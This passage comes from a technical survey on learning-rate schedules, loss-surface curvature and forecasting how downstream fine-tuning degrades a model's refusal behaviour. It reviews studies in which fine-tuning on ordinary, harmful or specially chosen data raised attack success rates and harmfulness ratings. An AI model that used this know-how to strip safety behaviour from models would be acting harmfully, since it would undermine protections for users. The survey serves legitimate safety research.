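$$\eta_k = \eta_{\max}\left(\frac{1+a}{2} + \frac{1-a}{2}\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps after warm-up and $a$ is the final rate as a fraction of the peak. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of $a$. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run, then lowers it, typically over the last 10 to 20% of the steps.

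These schedules give runs of different lengths in model time, which is the sum of the learning rates over the steps. With a peak learning rate of 0.001 and 100,000 steps after warm-up, a constant schedule lasts 100 units of model time. A WSD schedule that falls linearly to zero over the last 20,000 steps lasts 90, and a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak lasts 55.

### Annealing on a fixed loss surface

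On this clock, the drift is the same under every schedule and only the noise scale changes. Along a direction with curvature $h$ and gradient variance $c$ across examples, a run that starts at the minimum has variance

$$V(t) = \frac{c}{S}\int_0^t e^{-2h(t-u)}\,\eta(u)\,du,$$

where $S$ is the batch size. The exponential discounts old noise. In a sharp direction only the most recent learning rates matter, while in a flat direction the whole schedule counts. The table gives the final variance for the three runs above, with $c/S = 1$ in every direction.

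| Curvature | Constant | WSD to zero | Cosine to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.040 |

The WSD run's final decay reduces the variance by 80% at a curvature of 1, but by only 13% where the loss is flat. Annealing therefore removes jitter in sharp directions without undoing earlier wandering in flat ones. The cosine run wanders less in flat directions because its learning rate is lower for most of the run. As before, the figures for flat directions are probably too high for SGD, because it usually has little noise there.

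Annealing has a much larger effect on jumps. Suppose a barrier's height is ten times the temperature at the peak learning rate. Summing the Eyring–Kramers escape rates over 20,000 steps of linear decay gives the same chance of escape as about 1,600 steps at the peak. If the basin and barrier stay the same, nearly all the risk of a jump comes before annealing.

### Curvature rises as the learning rate falls

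In practice the loss surface around the weights changes too. At the edge of stability, the sharpness stays near a limit of $2/\eta$, so lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the limit from 2,000 to 20,000. This limit comes from full-batch gradient descent and does not give the curvature of a language model trained with Adam, but measurements on language models also show curvature rising as the learning rate falls.

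Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of pre-training checkpoints and measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions with and without the noise. For small noise, this divergence is half the noise variance times the trace of the Fisher matrix on ordinary text, so it measures average curvature rather than curvature in the sharpest direction. Two of their five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used WSD schedules. In both, the divergence stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

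Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 billion parameters and estimated the trace of the Hessian. Models trained with a decaying learning rate ended with a trace two to three times as high as a model trained at a constant rate. Because the researchers chose the schedules, this is better evidence that decay raises the trace than measurements on public checkpoints are.

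### Half the squared displacement times the curvature

Let $\Delta$ be the displacement of the weights during some later stage, such as fine-tuning. A Taylor expansion of the original loss gives

$$L(w+\Delta) - L(w) \approx \nabla L(w)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

After long training the average gradient is small, so the second term dominates. Writing $\kappa = \Delta^\top H\Delta/|\Delta|^2$ for the curvature along the displacement,

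$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac12\,|\Delta|^2\,\kappa.$$

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this forecast for the loss of pre-trained abilities. For a fine-tuned behaviour, the Fisher matrix $F$ replaces $H$, and the first term is exactly zero.

A high learning rate in pre-training keeps $\kappa$ low, and a low one in fine-tuning limits $|\Delta|$, so by the formula both can reduce forgetting. If annealing triples the curvature, a displacement 42% shorter does the same damage.

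At a low fine-tuning rate the model also learns less in a given number of steps, so a fair comparison uses runs that reach the same fine-tuning loss. Under gradient flow the learning rate would then make no difference, because every run would follow the same path and slower ones would just take more steps. Any advantage of a low rate at matched loss must therefore come from step size, noise or the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient.

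Watts and colleagues tested the forecast on 60-million-parameter models that they pre-trained and then fine-tuned on code. They put the actual displacement from each fine-tuning run into the formula. It usually overestimated the increase in pre-training loss, so it served as a rough upper bound. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became looser as that rate or the amount of pre-training increased.

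The quadratic formula is not always an upper bound for refusal. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 95% of the time, it gave only about half the true divergence when the refusal rate fell to 72%. The formula also requires the displacement, which is unknown until the later training has happened, so a forecaster has to estimate it from a pilot run.

### Overtraining and progressive sensitivity

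Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, showed that more pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word-fragments) scored up to 3% lower at following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion parameters, also tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

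All the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and a lower rate. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, annealing the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, which they call progressive sensitivity. Once the added damage exceeded the improvement from further pre-training, the final model became worse. This happened after fewer tokens when the perturbation was larger.

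Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning could delay the decline, but sometimes worsened performance on the new task. Even at the best rate for that task, perplexity on web text eventually worsened for four of the six fine-tuning datasets.

A two-layer linear network shows how progressive sensitivity can arise. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also increases the loss that later noise in the weights causes. If the network has $d$ inputs and the noise in each weight has variance $\gamma^2$, this increase is about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. Learning features weaker than $2d\gamma^2$ therefore makes the perturbed network worse. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, that threshold is 0.5. In this model, sensitivity grows with the number of features learned, even if the learning rate never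 falls.

### Decay or duration

Rofin and colleagues attribute more of the forgetting to learning-rate decay. They fine-tuned checkpoints from several pre-training runs for a fixed number of steps and measured the drop in general ability. In SmolLM3, forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates rose suddenly where the pre-training learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations by a steady amount across checkpoints until that point, then by much more. If the amount of pre-training were the main cause, both effects should have grown during the long phase when the learning rate was constant.

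The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues do not rule this out. They ended at the same learning rate, but a cosine run ten times as long also spends ten times as many steps below any given rate, so either the extra tokens or the extra low-rate training could have increased the sensitivity. Rofin and colleagues call their own evidence correlational. Training many models at a constant rate and annealing copies from several points in training, each for the same number of steps, would separate the two causes.

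Yano and colleagues pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using constant, WSD, linear and cosine schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on a standard instruction dataset, searching separately for its best learning rate. The constant schedule produced worse base models, with validation losses 0.071 and 0.127 above the best, but after fine-tuning those models had the best average scores on instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness.

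| Model and training | Lead of the constant rate after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 1.4 |

Mid-training is an extra stage on selected data between pre-training and fine-tuning. The runs in those rows kept the learning rate constant through both pre-training and mid-training. Each lead is over the best schedule that included some decay. The smallest leads could be due to the random seed, but the constant rate came first in all six comparisons.

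The link to curvature is less certain. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the Hessian trace correlated with the score after fine-tuning at $-0.709$. With only seven schedules, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A constant schedule also covers more model time than a decaying one with the same peak and number of steps, so curvature was not the only difference between these models.

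### Training for low curvature

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers curvature directly. Each update computes the gradient and moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. This approximately minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, which penalises sharp minima. The second gradient roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

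Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates, then compared pre-training loss between runs that had learned the new task equally well. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, this loss rose by about 0.1 after pre-training with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, or 80% less forgetting with SAM. Models pre-trained with SAM also forgot less when the two base models had the same loss, so SAM's advantage did not come simply from learning more slowly.

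Choosing a different schedule had similar effects without the extra computation. Higher peak rates consistently improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, although a moderate peak gave the best base model. For WSD schedules, annealing over 20% of the run gave the lowest base loss, but annealing over 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. Higher peak rates also reduced the curvature along the actual fine-tuning displacement, as the forecast requires. However, the displacement depends on the starting model, so this curvature is specific to a particular combination of pre-training and fine-tuning.

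Applying SAM only during the annealing phase kept much of its benefit, so Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a suite of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). Its scores then fell less than the standard model's after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, MetaMath (31% less) and StackMathQA (22% less), and on the general instruction dataset Tülu-3 (35% less). SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile, a dataset about music. A forecaster cannot rely on low average curvature alone, because curvature may still be high along the direction in which a particular dataset moves the weights.

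### The learning rate of the later stage

Rofin and colleagues also tested the effect of the fine-tuning rate, the other half of the forecast. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH at a range of constant rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations had also moved further from those of the base model, as measured by the average angle between the main directions of variation in each.

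To explain this, Rofin and colleagues examined single steps early in fine-tuning. The representations rotated roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while each further increase in length reduced the training loss by a smaller amount. Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and a step of 0.5 by 0.375, so the longer step causes 27% more rotation per unit of loss reduction. Later checkpoints, which were more sensitive, behaved as if the learning rate had been raised. Their representations rotated more per step, and they were more prone to overshoot.

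They argue that the difference isn't simply due to the size of the updates, since all the runs reached the same loss. But two runs can reach the same loss after moving very different distances in weight space. Testing the displacement formula would require measuring how far each run moved and the curvature along its path, as in the work by Watts and colleagues. The matched loss was also the training loss, so the result does not show how low the learning rate can go before performance on new instructions suffers.

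The advantage of a low rate in the later stage extends to image classifiers. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) trained networks on successive groups of classes from the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Decaying rates and low initial rates generally caused less forgetting than higher constant ones. But of the three schedules tested, the one that decayed continuously gave the lowest average accuracy, because the network learned the new classes less well.

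### Capabilities and dispositions

The four studies of language models agree that the schedule with the lowest pre-training loss does not always give the best model after fine-tuning, and that models with higher measured curvature tend to lose more. The studies are not fully independent, because Springer is also an author of the later study of SAM, and three of the four used OLMo models.

They also measured mainly capabilities, using benchmark scores, perplexity and loss on ordinary text. None tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests keeps refusing them. Such a disposition usually comes from fine-tuning, so its sensitivity depends partly on the schedule of the fine-tuning run that created it. But these studies varied the schedules of pre-training and mid-training, and the learning rate of the later stage that degraded the model.

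Annealing could make refusal more or less sensitive to weight changes. If $p$ is the probability of refusal and $s$ is how strongly a weight changes the log-odds of refusing, the Fisher value for that weight is $p(1-p)s^2$. Raising the refusal rate from 95% to 99% lowers $p(1-p)$ from 0.0475 to 0.0099, so refusal becomes less sensitive unless $s$ more than doubles. Annealing might make refusals more reliable and also increase $s$. A forecaster can measure the projected Fisher matrix before and after the decay phase to see which effect is larger.

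### Raising the learning rate again

A developer who starts a new stage from an annealed model often raises the learning rate again, which is called re-warming. In the SDE, this restores the noise. At a learning rate of 0.001, the variance along a direction with curvature 1 would climb from 0.0001 most of the way back to 0.0005 within about 1,000 steps, and the chance of a jump would return to what it was before annealing. A forecast based on the low final rate of the previous stage would no longer apply.

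Re-warming also applies large steps while the curvature is still high. Suppose $\eta h$ was 1 in the sharpest direction at the peak rate, and the curvature tripled during annealing. Returning immediately to the old peak rate raises $\eta h$ to 3, above the stability limit of 2, so the weights overshoot until the curvature falls. Raising the rate gradually gives the curvature time to fall. This overshooting may contribute to the "stability gap", a dip in performance at the start of continued pre-training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the gap as still lacking a good theoretical explanation.

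Re-warming can still help a model learn new data. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Gupta and colleagues in which raising the rate and then lowering it again gave better results on new data than continuing at the decayed rate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that networks trained on earlier data generalised best when the rate rose to ten times its initial value in the second stage. Neither result is evidence that the model keeps what it learned before.

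An alternative is to hold the rate constant across stages, which avoids re-warming. Researchers call this an infinite schedule. In *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), a model pre-trained on web text was then trained on computer code, and every infinite schedule tested left a lower loss on the web text than a cosine schedule did. Yano and colleagues studied repeated annealing and found that, when pre-training had already lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak, holding it there during mid-training gave better fine-tuned models than lowering it to zero.

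### Laws that predict loss curves

Diffusion models of training have had their clearest success in predicting how pre-training loss depends on the schedule. The variance formula above is the starting point. Noise adds half the curvature times the variance to the loss in each direction. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, summing over directions $i$ with curvatures $h_i$ gives a total proportional to

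$$\int_0^t K(t-u)\,\frac{\eta(u)}{S(u)}\,du, \qquad K(t) = \sum_i h_i^2\,e^{-2h_i t}.$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, call $K$ the forgetting kernel because it describes how the effect of old noise fades, not how the model loses what it has learned. With a suitable spread of curvatures, the sum of exponentials decays like a power of time. Their law for the full loss adds the effect of noise to the error that noise-free training would leave, with larger errors producing more noise. It reproduces the usual shape of a WSD run, in which the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and then drops sharply when the rate decays.

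The theorem covers a linear model, but the formula also predicted the loss of language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted it to one run whose learning rate fell in two steps, and it accurately predicted the loss curves of cosine and WSD runs. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) similarly predicts the loss of transformers trained on images by adding a gradient-noise term to a noise-free curve.

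Luo and colleagues began with experiments. Their law predicts the loss from a power of the summed learning rate, then subtracts an amount for each reduction in the rate. This amount grows gradually over later steps. Once fitted to three runs, the law predicted the loss under unseen schedules with a mean error of about 0.004 to 0.005, for models of 25 to 400 million parameters. They could derive most of the formula from SGD on a quadratic loss, but not how the growth of the subtracted amount depends on the current learning rate. They suspect that changing the rate also changes the local curvature of the loss, which a quadratic loss with a fixed Hessian cannot represent.

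Two studies from 2026 refine which quantities such a law should include. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, trained models of up to 300 million parameters with plain SGD. Runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate at each point in model time had nearly the same loss, whichever of the two settings the researchers had changed. A developer could therefore enlarge the batch instead of annealing the learning rate and get nearly the same reduction in loss. The result does not show whether this would also leave the model less fragile, because models with equal loss can differ in curvature.

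Liu, Zheng and colleagues found in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that the learning rate divided by the size of the weights predicts loss better than the learning rate alone. Across 26 comparisons in which this ratio followed the same path, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025, well below the variation between random seeds. When they transferred a fitted law to a training method that keeps the size of the weights constant, the error was 12.9 times as large with the plain learning rate as with the ratio. So a forecaster who compares runs with different weight decay should also track the size of the weights.

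Even loss predictions this accurate do not predict behaviour, and relying on them can lead to choosing the wrong schedule. When Li, Chen and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, they got a WSD-like schedule whose learning rate fell far below 10% of its peak, and it did give the lowest loss in a real run. In the experiments by Yano and colleagues, however, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with no decay had a loss 0.127 above the best and still scored highest after fine-tuning. They also point out that the stated scope of another loss law, which describes the effect of annealing, excludes later training on a different kind of data.

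A law for behaviour would need the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. In the WSD example above, suppose the behaviour loss has curvature 10 along a single direction. If the training loss has curvature 1 along that direction, annealing reduces the expected behaviour loss from 0.0025 to 0.0005. If the training loss is flat along it, annealing reduces the expected behaviour loss only from 0.50 to 0.43. In the flat case, the direction contributes nothing to the training loss under either schedule, so even a perfect fit to the training-loss curve would contain no information about that direction. A forecaster could instead measure the behaviour loss at checkpoints under one schedule, fit a law of the same form, and test it on a run with a different schedule.

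## Forecasting what a downstream user's fine-tuning will do

When someone downloads a model and fine-tunes it on other data, the average gradient of the new loss is usually nonzero at the starting weights, so it moves them from the first step. Whether a behaviour such as refusal lasts then depends mainly on how far this gradient moves the weights in directions that affect the behaviour.

### Drift against noise

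Take one direction to which the behaviour is sensitive. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the new loss along it, and $c$ the variance of that gradient across examples. While both stay roughly constant, $k$ steps of SGD give

$$\text{drift} = \eta k g, \qquad \text{noise} = \eta\sqrt{kc/S}.$$

Drift overtakes noise after $c/(Sg^2)$ steps. With $g = 0.1$, $c = 10$ and a batch size of $S = 16$, this takes about 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps drift is four times as large as noise. The crossover doesn't depend on the learning rate. If it is measured in examples instead of steps, it doesn't depend on the batch size either, and comes after $c/g^2 = 1{,}000$ examples. Adam gives the same ratio of drift to noise for a single weight when noise dominates its gradient, because it divides both by the same number.

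At a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 steps produce a drift of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.025. The behaviour in the earlier diffusion example has curvature 10 and a starting refusal rate of 95%. If the new gradient pushes it towards compliance, the typical run ends with a refusal rate of about 82%, and 95% of runs end between 69% and 90%. Almost no runs end with a higher refusal rate than they started with, whereas half do under pure diffusion.

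The noise that hides the gradient $g$ early in a run also makes it hard to measure. An average over 1,000 examples has a standard error of 0.1, as large as $g$ itself, and halving the error takes 4,000 examples. If a user trains repeatedly on the same 100 examples, the relevant gradient is the average over those 100, which varies between randomly drawn sets of that size with a standard deviation of 0.32. Two users who draw 100 examples from the same source could therefore get very different drifts, so the forecaster needs the actual dataset or many samples like it.

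### Direct overlap and bent paths

Max Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, worked out how fast drift alone damages a behaviour. (This is a different Springer from the author of the overtraining study.) They use gradient flow, so their theory has no noise. Let $g$ now stand for the whole gradient vector of the new loss at the starting weights, and $H$ for the Hessian of the new loss. At first the displacement is $-tg$. Moving the weights changes the gradient to about $g - tHg$, and integrating this over time gives

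$$\delta(t) = -tg + \tfrac12t^2Hg + O(t^3).$$

The behaviour loss is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. If $g$ has a component in the sensitive directions, the first term dominates and

$$B \approx \tfrac12t^2\,g^\top Fg,$$

so the damage grows as the square of time. If $g$ has no such component, the first term does no damage, and the second gives

$$B \approx \tfrac18t^4\,(Hg)^\top F(Hg).$$

Fine-tuning that starts out harmless can damage the behaviour later, because the curvature of the new loss changes the direction in which the weights move. Suppose the behaviour depends on a weight $y$ but not on $x$, and the new loss contains a term $bxy$. At first only $x$ moves. As $x$ moves, the slope of the loss in $y$ grows in proportion to time, so $y$ moves in proportion to the square of time. The damage is proportional to $y^2$, so it grows as the fourth power of time.

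The table compares these cases with noise alone, using the settings of the previous example. Both drifts reach a displacement of 0.1 in the sensitive direction after 1,000 steps.

| Steps | Noise alone | Direct overlap | Bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 500 | 0.0016 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000 | 0.0031 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 0.0063 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A forecaster would learn almost nothing about the bent path from a pilot run of 100 steps, because noise does about 60 times as much damage as the bent path over that period. By 2,000 steps, the bent path has done four times as much damage as direct overlap.

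The fourth-power law needs several assumptions. A few directions must account for nearly all the curvature of the behaviour loss, and the starting gradient must be almost perpendicular to them. The vector $Hg$ must also have a component along them whose size, weighted by $F^{1/2}$, is at least some constant $\gamma$. Max Springer and colleagues also assume that the model starts at an optimum for the behaviour, though a weaker local condition is enough. The damage they call inevitable follows from assuming the coupling $\gamma$, and the theory does not show that ordinary fine-tuning data produce this coupling.

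The proof also has a gap. It allows an error of order $t^3$ in the behaviour loss, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term it is meant to leave intact. When the behaviour loss is a KL divergence and the starting gradient is exactly harmless, the cubic term vanishes, since otherwise the divergence would be negative on one side of the starting point. The fourth power then survives, but its coefficient also depends on how the behaviour loss curves further out. With a behaviour loss of $\tfrac12F(y-ax^2)^2$, for instance, a path that bends along the curve $y = ax^2$ does no damage at all. So the law gives a plausible growth rate but no guaranteed minimum. (The published version also multiplies by the behaviour's curvature a second time, although the definition of $\gamma$ already includes it.)

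At first, even a small direct overlap can outweigh the effect of the bent path. In the example, a gradient of only 0.01 along $y$ would cause more movement than the bending for the first 100 steps. Growth should therefore be near the second power early on, even where the fourth power dominates later.

### What the overlap score predicts

Max Springer and colleagues tested whether the behaviour's curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm. They measured harmfulness only before and after fine-tuning, so their experiments did not test either exponent.

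To estimate the curvature, they took gradients on 100 safe responses from the BeaverTails dataset, randomly projected each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and computed the Fisher matrix. Its eigenvalues fell steeply in every module, but this was partly guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The responses also came from a dataset instead of the model, which can badly distort the Fisher matrix of a reliable behaviour.

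The overlap score puts the weight change $\Delta W$ from a finished run into the quadratic formula:

$$\text{score} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of the matrix and $R$ is the random projection. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A second model rated the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings after full fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

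| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions known to weaken refusal | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
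| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the openly harmful data had much higher overlap scores than the benign datasets. The score missed the 100 instructions known to weaken refusal, which look harmless but did nearly as much damage as the bad advice. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Max Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, or that bending matters more when the update is constrained, but they tested neither explanation. They also describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the weight change $\Delta W$, so a forecaster would first have to do a pilot run.

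They did not measure the bending term because they thought the second-order calculation would take too much compute. But the formula needs only the product $Hg$, not the full Hessian. Taking the dot product of $Hg$ with the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability and averaging the squares gives $(Hg)^\top F(Hg)$. Checking the exponent also takes little compute. It requires measuring the behaviour loss at several checkpoints to see whether doubling the time multiplies the loss by about 2, 4 or 16. A sudden fall in refusals is not enough to determine the exponent, because a steady change in the log-odds can look sudden when a test counts only the most probable response.

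In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on whether direct overlap is necessary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% to 85.7% in a version given extra refusal training on 256 examples, and from 0% to 59.6% in a version given 10,000. The researchers then selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data.

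| Model | Random 100 | Least similar 100 | Least similar 100, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding gradients similar to those of harmful data usually reduced the damage to refusal but never prevented it, and once made it worse. Either curved training paths or a poor measure of overlap would explain this. The measure could be poor because the gradient of harmful data may not contain all the directions that refusal depends on.

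### Whether refusal has directions of its own

If refusal had its own directions in weight space, a user could remove the part of each update that lies along them and keep the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the main directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version, then repeated the tests with the weight change from training on safe responses alone.

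The researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful responses, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. These directions contained no more of either update than random directions did. But after training on mathematics, the part they contained raised accuracy more than a random part of the same size, and after training on harmful responses, it raised harmfulness more. When the researchers mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics problems and removed the candidate directions from the update, accuracy and harmfulness both fell.

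No other shared set of directions looked specific to safety either. For the aligned models, the updates from mathematics and harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes had less in common with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

This is a serious objection to defences that filter updates, but less serious for the forecasts. The formula $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ holds whether or not the same directions matter for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues also took their directions from weight changes, not from the Fisher matrix. However, their result makes the assumptions of the fourth-power law less likely to hold. If useful learning and refusal depend on the same directions, most new data will overlap with them from the start, and the damage will grow as the square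 of time.

Guo and colleagues partly address this, although they did not design their work to do so. They compared the Fisher matrices for refusing harmful requests and for answering science questions. The largest eigenvalue in each block accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusal and 27% for science, and in one late layer for 72% and 22%. The curvature for refusal may therefore be unusually concentrated, but this does not show that its main directions differ from those of other abilities. The comparison may also be unfair, because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, and similar responses give similar gradients.

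They also found that training on 100 ordinary examples multiplied the curvature for refusal in part of the last layer by 11.2, but the curvature for science by only 1.2. They interpret the increase as what makes refusal fragile. It could equally result from the loss of refusal, because they computed the gradients on refusals regardless of how the model would have answered. In the one-weight example, the squared gradient on a refusal is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the refusal rate. It rises from 0.0025 to 0.56 as the rate falls from 95% to 25%, with no change in how strongly the weight controls refusal.

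### A pull towards pre-training

Some predictors don't need sensitive directions. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. A model of limited size must divide its capacity between datasets, and the larger dataset gets more.

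Suppose a model has learned a large pre-training dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then learns a little of something else. Under their theorem, the fit to both gets worse, by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta\mathrm{KL}_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta\mathrm{KL}_2.$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the increase in the model's KL divergence from it. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pre-training dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

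The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. It does not include the learning rate, number of steps or order of training, so it cannot predict when a behaviour will fail. It predicts that alignment is lost faster than pre-training, which is a weaker claim than that the model returns to its pre-trained distribution. The experiments support the stronger claim. Performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly until the model was near its pre-trained distribution, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

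*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tested which way fine-tuning moves a model, by training two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen for either large or moderate gradients. Large-gradient examples left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its pre-trained version than moderate-gradient examples did (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). They also led to a higher attack success rate (18.4% against 5.8%). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model that had moved further in an arbitrary direction would probably not have ended closer to its pre-trained version, so this is evidence of a pull back towards that version. But many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, which an aligned model seldom gives, so some of the movement may have been a change of style. The gradients pointed slightly more towards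 the pre-trained model in parts of the last layer, but not in the middle layers.

### Rebound and relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, do include training steps. Their formula is easiest to follow for a response of one token, when training on a prompt affects only that prompt. Let $a$ be the probability of refusing, $q^+$ the distribution of responses when the model refuses, $q^-$ the distribution when it complies, and $p$ the distribution of responses in the new data. One step of fine-tuning changes $a$ by approximately

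$$\eta\,a(1-a)\Bigl[(q^+-q^-)\cdot p \;-\; a|q^+|^2 + (1-a)|q^-|^2\Bigr].$$

They call the term containing $p$ the driving force and the remaining terms the rebound force. The quantity $|q|^2$, the sum of the squared probabilities, is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten refusals. At a refusal rate of 95%, with compliant answers spread thinly over many possibilities, the rebound force is about $-0.95$ with one refusal and $-0.095$ with ten. A model trained on varied refusals should therefore lose them more slowly.

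The two forces are parts of a single gradient and cancel exactly when the new data match the model's own responses, so the rebound force does not move a model by itself. In a real network, how training on one prompt affects the response to another also depends on a kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of different outputs. The kernel determines how much training on recipes changes the answers to dangerous requests. The theory assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays nearly constant, so the theory applies only to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data.

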